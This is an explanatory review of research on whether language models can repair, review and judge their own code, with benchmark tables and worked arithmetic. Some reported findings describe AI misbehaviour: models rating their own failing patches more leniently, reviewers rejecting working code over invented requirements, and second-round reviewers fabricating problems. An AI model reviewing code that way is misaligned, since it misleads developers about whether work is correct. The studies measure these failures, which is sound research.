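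İşcan's result is also less secure than the main comparison suggests. In a separate sample of 60 cases, three were solved only with the placebo and one only with the real tests, though that sample is too small to overturn the main result.

In both studies, showing a small model its failed program without test results worked worse than blind resampling, and adding test results gave no clear advantage over it. İşcan's two best conditions tied at 26, even though the prompts with code and test results were more than three times as long.

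İşcan later divided the tasks by how close the earlier attempts had come and found a possible exception. Feedback solved ten more cases than blind resampling when the best earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, but eight fewer when it had passed none. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but İşcan found it only after seeing the results. In follow-up experiments on the near misses, showing models their own code did no better than a placebo.

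### When the diagnosis is wrong

Test output is accurate even when it doesn't help, but an explanation of a bug can be wrong, as many of GPT-4's were in 2023. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models 538 faulty Python programs that the models had not written. Each program was presented once with a correct diagnosis and once with a confidently worded but incorrect one.

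One program contained a call to `to_back()`, but the programmer had misspelt the method's name as `to_backt()` in its definition. The incorrect diagnosis attributed the bug to a different method, `to_right()`, and described how to change it. One model made that change and did not correct the misspelling.

The table shows the share of programs that passed every test after the repair.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Incorrect diagnosis |
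|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% |

The three models with downloadable weights (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder) did worse with an incorrect diagnosis than with none. When Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked the models whether these diagnoses identified the real cause, they usually answered no. A model can identify a bad diagnosis when asked to assess it, yet still act on it when asked to change the code.

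Jaiswal and colleagues call this "blind obedience", which is too strong, because every model still repaired more than half the programs after an incorrect diagnosis. The diagnoses were also unusually forceful, with explicit instructions about what to change and where. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning in these tests.

The researchers then tested whether models could recover from this damage. They took cases where following an incorrect diagnosis had made a program fail more tests, and gave the model up to five more incorrect diagnoses. The model then had five attempts to repair the program using test results alone. Most of the programs still failed. But only cases where the model had repeatedly failed were left by then, so they may have been harder than average. The model also started each recovery from the damaged code. The researchers did not try blind resampling, which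 would have discarded that code.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Both placebo studies used small models and short functions, so their results may not apply to the models that developers use for large projects. If anchoring does become less harmful as first attempts improve, it may matter little for the best current models.

Larger models can still make a program worse when they retry. *FindStatBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs for combinatorial mathematics, gave models one retry after showing them the examples they had failed. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 37.8% to 42.7%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 49.3% to 50.9%. But Qwen's results improved on 385 tasks and got worse on 274. The test did not include blind resampling, so the net gain could come from the second attempt alone.

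*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared retry methods under spending limits on 100 programming-contest problems. One method was to write two programs independently and keep the one that passed more of the examples in the problem statement. This raised the scores of four of the five models by 4 to 15 points. The fifth, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already solved 99% of the problems.

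Only two of the models could also run the other method, in which a model criticised its own program and revised it if it found a fault. This differs slightly from self-repair because the model criticised every program, not only those that had failed a test. Qwen3-Next stayed at 76% with revision but reached 82% with two independent programs. DeepSeek fell from 99% to 98% with revision. Revision was cheaper in practice, though, at $0.025 per problem for Qwen3-Next compared with $0.038 for two programs.

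On longer tasks, a record of earlier failures can help. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands. Each agent had five attempts per task, made either independently or in sequence. In a sequence, each new attempt began with a summary of the previous one and whether it had passed the tests.

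| Model | Solved at least once in five independent attempts | Solved at least once in five successive attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 74.1% | 77.6% |

Successive attempts did better than independent ones with all three models, by an average of about five points, or four to five tasks. The budget counts attempts rather than tokens, so it does not fully reflect the extra work of summarising each failure. The paper also reports a second score, on which independent attempts lead by 82.0% to 76.9%, but it appears to count the best result only for independent attempts.

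This setup may avoid some anchoring because each attempt started in a fresh copy of the environment. The agent could learn from a summary of its failure without having the failed work to edit. The result also depended on the tests. Without them, a model had to choose among its independent attempts itself, while the successive method kept the last attempt. Independent attempts then averaged 72.3%, compared with 69.3% for successive attempts. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower after five successive attempts than after one.

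Nobody seems to have published an equal-budget comparison of self-repair and blind resampling for frontier models fixing bugs in whole repositories. Some evidence from shorter programs suggests that strong models make good use of test results. In the *Anchored Self-Play* study described earlier, GPT-5.2 could fix more than twice as many of smaller models' faulty programs when it saw test results as well as the program. Because it saw the faulty program either way, the improvement came from the test results. But the comparison does not show how often GPT-5.2 would have succeeded by starting from scratch.

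## How well do models judge their own code?

A failed test at least shows the model that something is wrong. Without tests, the model has to judge for itself whether the program needs fixing. It can miss a real error, or see one in a working program and break the program while trying to improve it.

### Revising without outside information

An influential early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that models often replaced correct answers with wrong ones after reviewing them. Four models answered questions, reviewed their own answers and then answered again, for up to two rounds. The table shows the share of correct answers to school maths problems and to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

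| Model | Maths: first answer | After one review | After two | Everyday knowledge: first answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

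Earlier researchers who reported gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's maths score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, because the model could not change an answer that was already right. Without it, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

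They also found that some gains came from giving the model better instructions the second time. When they moved the full instructions for one writing task into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% at the first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. Tests of refactoring can have a similar problem. If only the second prompt asks for tidy code, an improvement may only reflect the added instruction.

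These models are old, and newer ones do better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that, in pooled results from several newer models, revision without outside information raised accuracy on every benchmark. The share of correct answers that became wrong after revision still depended on the task. It was at most 2.1% on SAT, a set of logic problems whose solutions are easy to check, and as high as 13.25% on two collections of very hard questions.

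### Correcting a mistake only when it looks like someone else's

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it doesn't know the right answer or because it doesn't use what it knows. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by showing a model the same mistake in two places.

In one example, Tsui used the question "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer 3. When Tsui put the wrong answer at the start of the model's own reply and let the model continue from there, it ended the reply without correcting the 3. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model responded that the answer is 2.

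The blind-spot rate compares how often a model reaches the right answer in each version:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in its own reply) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message).

On school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when a mistake was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 97%.

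The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in long reasoning. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's own reply, the average blind spot fell by 89.3%. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Questions | Mistake in own reply | Mistake in user's message | Mistake in own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
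| School maths with planted mistakes | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths with mistakes from real model solutions | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

So the models could correct many of these mistakes but usually didn't. Tsui attributes this to their training examples, which mostly show polished answers. In five common training datasets, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 answers from reasoning models, which contain many such words, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

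Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. Some did slightly better when the mistake was in their own reply. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without this reasoning, averaged 84.3% with it and 11.7% without it. Adding "Wait" raised the score without reasoning to 86.8%. Many coding agents now run on reasoning models, so the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to how often a current agent overlooks its own bugs.

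The figure also comes from mistakes that Tsui inserted, in maths and logic rather than code. Smaller models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had made themselves, even when Tsui moved those mistakes into the user's message so that they appeared to be the user's.

Every question in the benchmark also contains a mistake, so these scores can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

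### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

A coding agent often writes a change and reviews it in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes the review more lenient. Models wrote patches (code changes) for SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. The projects' tests showed which patches worked. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common.

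They used three formats:

- **New conversation:** the patch appeared in a user's message, with nothing to suggest that the model had written it.
- **Same reply:** the model wrote the patch and rated it straight away.
- **Later turn:** the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

The AUROC measures how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

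| Format | AUROC for the model's own patches |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Later turn | 0.92 |
| Same reply | 0.89 |

When models rated their own patches in a new conversation, they scored a failing patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 pairs, compared with about 11 of 100 when they gave the rating in the same reply as the patch. Scores rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so an agent that submits every patch it rates above, for example, 7 would let more bad ones through. When one model rated another's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in all the formats, which suggests that the formats alone did not cause the leniency.

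The 0.99 is surprisingly high, given how often models miss bugs in other studies. SWE-bench's issues and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is more informative than either figure alone, because the model judged its own patches in both cases.

### Preferring a familiar style

A model might also favour its own code even when it isn't told who wrote it. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, gave models pairs of solutions to short Python tasks and asked which was better, without saying which model wrote each one. For each pair of models, both judged the two models' solutions, and so did a third model. If one model's code was simply better, all three judges should have favoured it about equally.

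Only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a clear preference for its own code. It chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the neutral judge, chose Claude's solution 63.4% of the time, 11.8 points less, and DeepSeek chose Claude's over its own 64.2% of the time.

Much of this seems to be a preference for documented code. When only one solution had a docstring (a description at the top of a function, as in the earlier `last_items` example), Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. It also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when both solutions came from other models, Gemini and DeepSeek.

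Barkhordar and Thapa then removed the docstrings, comments and type hints from every solution and replaced local names with neutral ones such as `v0`. After this change, Claude chose its own solution 47.8% of the time, 1.1 points less often than Gemini chose Claude's solution. Before the change, DeepSeek, whose code is terse, had preferred the other model's solution in every pair.

The models were also poor at recognising their own work. When they were shown one solution and asked whether they had written it, their accuracy was between 49% and 58%, after adjusting for each model's tendency to answer yes. When they were shown two, most tended to pick the longer one as their own.

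These results do not explain the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found. Their models rated the same patches in different formats, so a preference for style cannot account for the change in ratings. Khullar and colleagues think models recognise their own answers in some way, because the leniency mostly disappeared for other models' patches. Familiar code could influence a model even if the model cannot identify it when asked, but neither study tested this directly.

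The two biases need different precautions. Opening a new conversation removes the signs that the model wrote the patch, but a model biased towards docstrings will still favour code that has them, including its own. The style study tested mostly small or fast models, on functions averaging 7 to 20 lines, so the preference might be weaker or stronger in the long changes that people usually want reviewed.

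### Rejecting code that works

A model can judge code badly without being lenient. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the description. The models could not run code. Each of the more than 700 tasks had one correct program and one buggy one, none written by the models as part of the study.

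With the simplest prompt, the model only had to answer yes or no. With the fullest, it also had to explain any problem and fix it. The table shows the results on HumanEval.

| Model | Correct programs rejected: yes or no only | With explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted: yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
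| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The fuller prompt made every model stricter. GPT-4o rejected the four buggy programs it had previously accepted, but it also rejected an additional 77 correct ones. Asking for an explanation made the judgement worse. The models had to give their verdict first, so they could not use the explanation to reach it. The request to fix the code may also have suggested that there was something to fix.

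In almost half of the 4,190 mistaken rejections that came with an explanation, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would prove it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that was not in the task description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

Some of these rejections may be more reasonable than they look. As with `last_items`, a short description can have several sensible readings, and the benchmark's official solution follows only one. Jin and Chen acknowledge this problem. The models' true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than reported.

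The explanations were also unreliable when the verdict was right. Another model checked the explanations for correctly rejected buggy programs against the known faults. At least 91% described the visible failure correctly, but only 38% to 75% identified the type of bug, depending on the model and benchmark. A model that repairs a program using an explanation that misidentifies the bug may change the wrong thing, as models did when Jaiswal and colleagues gave them false diagnoses.

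Jin and Chen tried to catch mistaken rejections by running the model's proposed fix alongside the original program. They accepted the original if it passed the tests and the fix either failed them or passed with the same results, which meant the fix was unnecessary. On HumanEval, this reduced the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the share of buggy programs accepted rose by no more than about two percentage points for any model.

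The improvement shows that many of the proposed fixes were unnecessary, but it does not help a reviewer who has no tests much, because the method used the benchmark's own tests as well as new ones written by GPT-4o. A programmer who already has good tests can run them on the original program and may not need the model's judgment.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

If earlier conversation makes a model lenient, a simple remedy is to paste the finished code into a new session and ask for a review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. Claude then reviewed all 30 under four conditions.

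Song scored the reviews with F1, which balances two things: the share of reported problems that are real (precision, P) and the share of real problems that the review reports (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Type of review | F1, all work | F1, programs only |
|---|---|---|
| One review in a fresh session | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| One review in the original session | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| One review in a fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% | 34.1% |
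| Two reviews in the original session | 21.7% | 31.9% |

One review in a fresh session clearly beat two reviews in the original session, but its lead over a single review in the original session could easily be due to chance. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over both. Song later excluded one run of the single-review condition because its records might not have been the model's own output, and the advantage over a single review was no longer clear.

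Even the result that held up is harder to interpret because Claude reviewed the Korean work in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh one. Using English could have helped the fresh reviews, since models often work best in English, or hurt them, since the scoring program compared their findings with Korean descriptions of the errors.

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) used the same 30 pieces of work to test whether a second round of review helps. This time, all reviews took place in fresh sessions and almost entirely in Korean. A new scoring program handled Korean word endings better, which raised the scores overall. The table gives averages per piece of work.

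| Type of review | Planted errors found, out of 5 | False alarms | F1, all work | F1, programs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Second round with the first reviewer's questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Second round with questions and the author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Second round with no information from the first | 3.10 | 9.70 | 26.3% | 25.5% |

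With questions and answers, the second round found 0.39 more real errors and raised 3.24 more false alarms, or about eight new false alarms for each new error. In one program, the reviewer found three real errors in the first round and reported seven more problems in the second. One of the seven was real, and the rest were remarks about style, possible slowness and hypothetical unusual cases. Song suggests that a reviewer under pressure to report something new will invent problems once it has found the easy errors.

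In a pilot, reviewers who saw the author's answers began to criticise those answers instead of the work. Telling them to focus on the work reduced the average number of false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5.

The scoring makes a second round look somewhat worse than it was. If a reviewer reported the same planted error twice, the repeat lowered precision, although a reader could merge the two reports in seconds. If the repeats are ignored and F1 is recalculated from the averages, the single review's lead over the question-and-answer version falls from about seven points to about four. Real problems that Song did not plant also counted as false alarms, but a manual check of 20 borderline cases found no real problems.

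The best result came from running three separate reviews and keeping only the findings that at least two of them reported. This raised F1 to 39.3%, compared with 37.6% for one review, a small gain for three times the work. So extra reviews can help when they are used to discard doubtful findings rather than to collect more.

### When revision pays

Whether revision helps depends on how many wrong programs it fixes and how many right ones it breaks. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes self-revision with these two rates. Let p be the share of programs that are right at first, c the share of wrong programs that revision fixes, and b the share of right programs that it breaks. Then

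change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pb.

Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong programs and 10% of right ones, and the model revises only the flagged programs. Among those, it fixes half of the wrong ones and breaks 40% of the right ones. The share of all wrong programs that get fixed is then c = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the share of all right programs that get broken is b = 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the result changes with the quality of the first attempts.

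| Right at first, out of 1,000 | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 160 | 24 | +13.6 points |
| 900 | 40 | 36 | +0.4 points |
| 950 | 20 | 38 | −1.8 points |
| 990 | 4 | about 40 | −3.6 points |

The critic is equally accurate in every row, but it does harm in the last two because there are few wrong programs to fix and many right ones to break. Revision fixes as many programs as it breaks when p = c/(c + b), which is about 91% here.

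A model that writes correct code more often therefore needs a critic that wrongly flags a smaller share of correct programs. If everything else stays the same, revision helps a model that is right 90% of the time as long as the critic flags fewer than 11.1% of correct programs. The limit falls to 5.3% for a model that is right 95% of the time and to 1% for one that is right 99% of the time.

The models in Jin and Chen's study rejected at least 20% of correct programs in every test without the filter, so they would fall well short. But a mistaken rejection does no damage if the proposed fix doesn't change the program's behaviour, which seems to have been true of many of their fixes.

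The experiment by Xiang and colleagues, in which Claude and Codex reviewed each other's programs, shows the same arithmetic with real code. Each reviewer fixed three of Claude's faulty drafts, so their results differed only because of how much working code they broke.

The limit still applies when the process is repeated. If both rates stayed the same in every round, accuracy would move towards c/(c + b) whatever its starting value. With the invented critic, accuracy would rise towards 91% for a writer that starts at 60%, and fall towards 91% for one that starts at 95%. In practice the rates change, since a model may fix its easiest mistakes in the first round.

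A strong writer's mistakes may also be harder to fix. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes on maths problems were calculation errors, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. A larger share of DeepSeek's mistakes came from setting up the problem wrongly. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its mistakes over three rounds of review, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. If a similar pattern holds for code, c falls as p rises. In the invented example, halving c to 0.20 would turn the 0.4-point gain at 90% into a 1.6-point loss.

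Revising does not always hurt a strong model's results. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Gemini Pro improved consistently, though on the hardest questions it improved less than weaker models did. It presumably left most of its correct answers alone. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that some methods that self-corrected often had lower final accuracy than methods that did so less often.

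Developers can try to train a more exact critic, for example with reinforcement learning, or require more agreement between reviews before changing anything. Suppose the invented critic reviews each program three times, and the model revises only the programs flagged at least twice. If the three reviews made mistakes independently, the critic would flag 89.6% of wrong programs but only 2.8% of right ones. For a writer that is right 95% of the time, the loss of 1.8 points would become a gain of 1.2. But three reviews by the same model are likely to share many mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

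## Does training a model to write better answers make it a better judge?

Training a model to write better code can also make it better at judging code, but the effect is weak and uneven, and it depends heavily on how the training works. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model to write programs that pass tests, but doesn't reward it for predicting which of its programs will pass. The model might still learn to do this, since people who get better at solving a kind of problem usually get better at marking solutions to it too.

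### Measuring the gap

The generation-verification gap measures how much better a model's answers get when a judge selects among them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a formal definition. If f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that judges them and J is the average score of a set of answers, then

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after selection by g) − J(all of f's answers).

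Selection can mean discarding the answers the judge rejects or giving more weight to those it rates highly. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model gains from checking its own work.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. As a judge, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
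| All answers | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Accepted answers | 540 | 160 | 77.1% |

The gap is 17.1 points. If the model accepted 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, it would keep 420 and 280. The accepted answers would still be 60% right, so the gap would be zero. In general, if p is the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers accepted and b the share of wrong answers accepted, then

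gap = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p.

The gap also depends on how well the model writes. Suppose training raises the share of right answers from 60% to 90%, but the model judges exactly as before. Then 95.3% of the answers it accepts are right, but the gap has fallen to 5.3 points because there are fewer mistakes to remove. A smaller gap is therefore not evidence of worse judgement. To allow for this, Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the distance to a perfect score. In this example, the relative gap rises from 43% to 53%.

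Lu and colleagues use the same calculation under the name "verifier gain". They tested it on 144 pairings of writer and judge, in which the writer kept trying until the judge accepted an answer or the writer reached a limit on attempts. The calculation predicted the actual improvement better with a limit of ten attempts than with three, as expected, because it assumes unlimited attempts.

An earlier OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), also separated judging an answer from explaining what is wrong with it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained the same model to write answers, judge whether an answer had flaws, and describe a flaw. To compare the three skills on one scale, they compared the quality of a single answer with that of the better of two, chosen using either the model's judgments or its critiques. When the choice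 was based on critiques, a person checked whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was.

For summaries of short texts, using the model's verdicts to pick answers worked better than using its critiques, and the difference was about the same for larger models. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words. But a verdict can also rest on clues such as writing style, which do not show what is wrong with the answer. For adding six-digit numbers, however, critiques worked better than verdicts, perhaps partly because a person or program threw out the invalid critiques.

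### Where checking helps and where it doesn't

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each one once. On school and competition maths, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers. With one method, in which the model reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

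Lu and colleagues' reasoning models don't seem to fit this pattern, since they gained little from checking their own answers, but the two studies used different generations of models and different measures.

On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one point for every model, whatever its size. A model that has learned a wrong answer is unlikely to detect the error when it checks its own work.

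Sudoku should have been the easiest case, since a finished grid is simple to check. The researchers used small four-by-four puzzles.

| Qwen-2 model | Puzzles solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The largest model's success rate nearly tripled, to about 26%, when it used its own judgement to select answers, but the smaller models did not improve. Song and colleagues suggest that training data contains many examples of people checking maths and few of people checking sudoku.

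A model can also train on the answers it has accepted and repeat the process. On school maths, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The model became more likely to get a question right on a single attempt, but less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. It had probably rejected some unusual but correct answers and settled on wrong answers to some questions.

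*The Future of Facts* gives more favourable evidence on how well models judge facts. The researchers taught eight models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models could recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

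This result differs from the trivia result mainly in the source of the wrong answers. In *The Future of Facts*, the researchers supplied them, while the models in Song and colleagues' experiment judged their own answers. A model can be good at rejecting other people's mistakes and still gain little from reviewing its own answers.

### Training on answers and training on verdicts

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* describes the most direct test of whether one skill carries over to the other. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5 at each of three sizes on maths problems, for 1,000 steps per copy.

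One copy learned to solve the problems. It made eight attempts at each, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. The training method, called GRPO, compares each reward r with the others in the same group:

A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

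The other copy was trained to judge solutions. It also wrote solutions, which a program labelled right or wrong, but it earned no reward for them. It was then given a problem and one of its own solutions, classified the solution as correct or incorrect, and earned a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label. The training method was otherwise the same.

Every batch had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Otherwise, a model that solved 90% of the problems could have earned 90% of the reward by calling every solution correct. The researchers also left out problems on which every attempt had failed, and drew the solutions from many problems.

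They then tested the models on solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the share of verdicts that were correct.

| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on answers left the smallest model's judgement almost unchanged, made the middle-sized one a worse judge, and helped the largest nearly as much as training on verdicts did. These results suggest that practice at solving problems has a small and unpredictable effect on judging. A fixed trade-off between the two skills should have made all three models worse judges.

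In the opposite direction, the effect was stronger. This table shows average results on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Solved after training on answers | Tokens per answer | Solved after training on verdicts | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

The models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, with much shorter answers. The researchers think the judging models are better at noticing when their reasoning has gone wrong, so they waste less time on pointless checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions and asked the 7B models to continue from there. The model trained to judge recovered much more often than the one trained to solve. A simpler explanation for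 part of the effect is that a model often has to work through a problem to judge a solution to it, so practice at judging may include a lot of practice at solving.

In a further test, the 1.5B model wrote several solutions to each problem, judged them all, and combined its verdicts with a majority vote. Adding the verdicts changed the score on four benchmarks by between −2.2 and +0.2 points after training on answers, and by between 0 and +3.4 points after training on verdicts. The largest gain is equivalent to about one more correct answer, because it came from a benchmark with only 30 problems.

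Alternating between the two kinds of training produced better solvers than training on answers alone. The gains were 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points for the smallest, middle and largest models. But all this evidence comes from maths problems with a single correct answer, and from models much smaller than those developers use. Labels for training a judge of code are also less reliable than those for maths, because a program can pass its tests and still contain faults.

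### Judging an answer and judging the reasoning behind it

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) covers more kinds of task, including programming. The researchers gave a 4B Qwen3 model general training, then used reinforcement learning to make five specialists, one each for maths, coding, science, following instructions, and using tools as an agent. They also built models that covered all five areas, either by combining the specialists or by training one model on everything at once.

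Each model then judged its own attempts. In one condition it saw only the final answer, and in the other it saw the reasoning as well. Models that wrote better answers tended to score higher as judges when they saw only the final answer (a correlation of 0.63), but lower when they also saw the reasoning (−0.53).

The positive correlation may partly reflect how the models were tested. Each model judged its own answers, and a model that writes better produces more correct ones. If the judging score is the share of correct verdicts, a model that accepts every answer will score higher as its writing improves, even though its judgement is no better.

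The negative correlation depends heavily on one model. The results appear to cover nine models, too few for either correlation to be statistically significant. The model trained on everything at once was among the best writers but scored only 58.1 for judging full reasoning, while the rest scored between 77.0 and 91.1. Without that model, the published scores give a correlation of only about −0.35. Also excluding the tool-use specialist, which was a fairly weak writer and the best judge, weakens it to about −0.16.

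The comparisons between individual models are more informative. The table shows some of the results on programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

| Training after the general stage | Problems solved | Judging score, final answer only | Judging score, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 84.4 | 95.7 |
| Coding | 65.0% | 87.5 | 94.2 |
| Using tools | 63.0% | 91.6 | 99.4 |
| All five, specialists combined by distillation | 63.3% | 85.0 | 94.7 |
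| All five at once | 63.2% | 72.3 | 76.1 |

Training on code raised the share of problems solved by nine points but barely changed how well the model judged its programs. Training on tool use improved both skills. The last two models were equally good at writing programs, yet their judging scores differed by 12.7 points on final answers and 18.6 points with reasoning. So how a model learns to write programs can affect its judgement more than how much its writing improves.

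Seeing the reasoning helped every model judge its programs, but it often made judgments worse when the task was to follow instructions exactly. For example, the reasoning might include a plan to write three bullet points when the answer has four. A judge that relies on the plan will miss the mistake. Something similar could happen in code review if an agent's summary describes a change that the agent did not fully make.

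### Training judges of code

In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed judging into the training of two coding models. For some problems, the model received a finished program and earned a reward for correctly judging whether it worked. For the rest, it wrote a program and earned a reward equal to the share of tests the program passed. The table shows how this mixture affected the 4B model's average score on code-writing benchmarks.

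| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 44.8 |
| Writing only | 45.7 |
| 80% writing, 20% judging | 47.2 |
| 50% writing, 50% judging | 46.2 |
| Judging only | 44.5 |

A small amount of training on judging improved the model's code writing. The 8B model also did better with the 20% mixture, scoring 51.5 compared with 49.8 when trained only on writing. The size of these gains is slightly uncertain because the researchers used one of the reported benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, to choose which version of each model to keep.

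Training the coding models only on judging did not help, unlike in the maths experiment. Ruan and colleagues think too much of it inclines a model to assess programs rather than write them. The experiments differed in other ways too. The maths models judged their own solutions, in balanced batches, while the coding models judged programs by another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The coding models had also already learned to reason at length, which may have left them less to gain.

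The trained model was still no better at choosing among its own finished programs. It wrote ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and judged each one 64 times, but keeping the program it accepted most often did not improve the score. Ruan and colleagues conclude that practice at judging helps a model while it is still working on a program, but not when it has only the finished program to judge.

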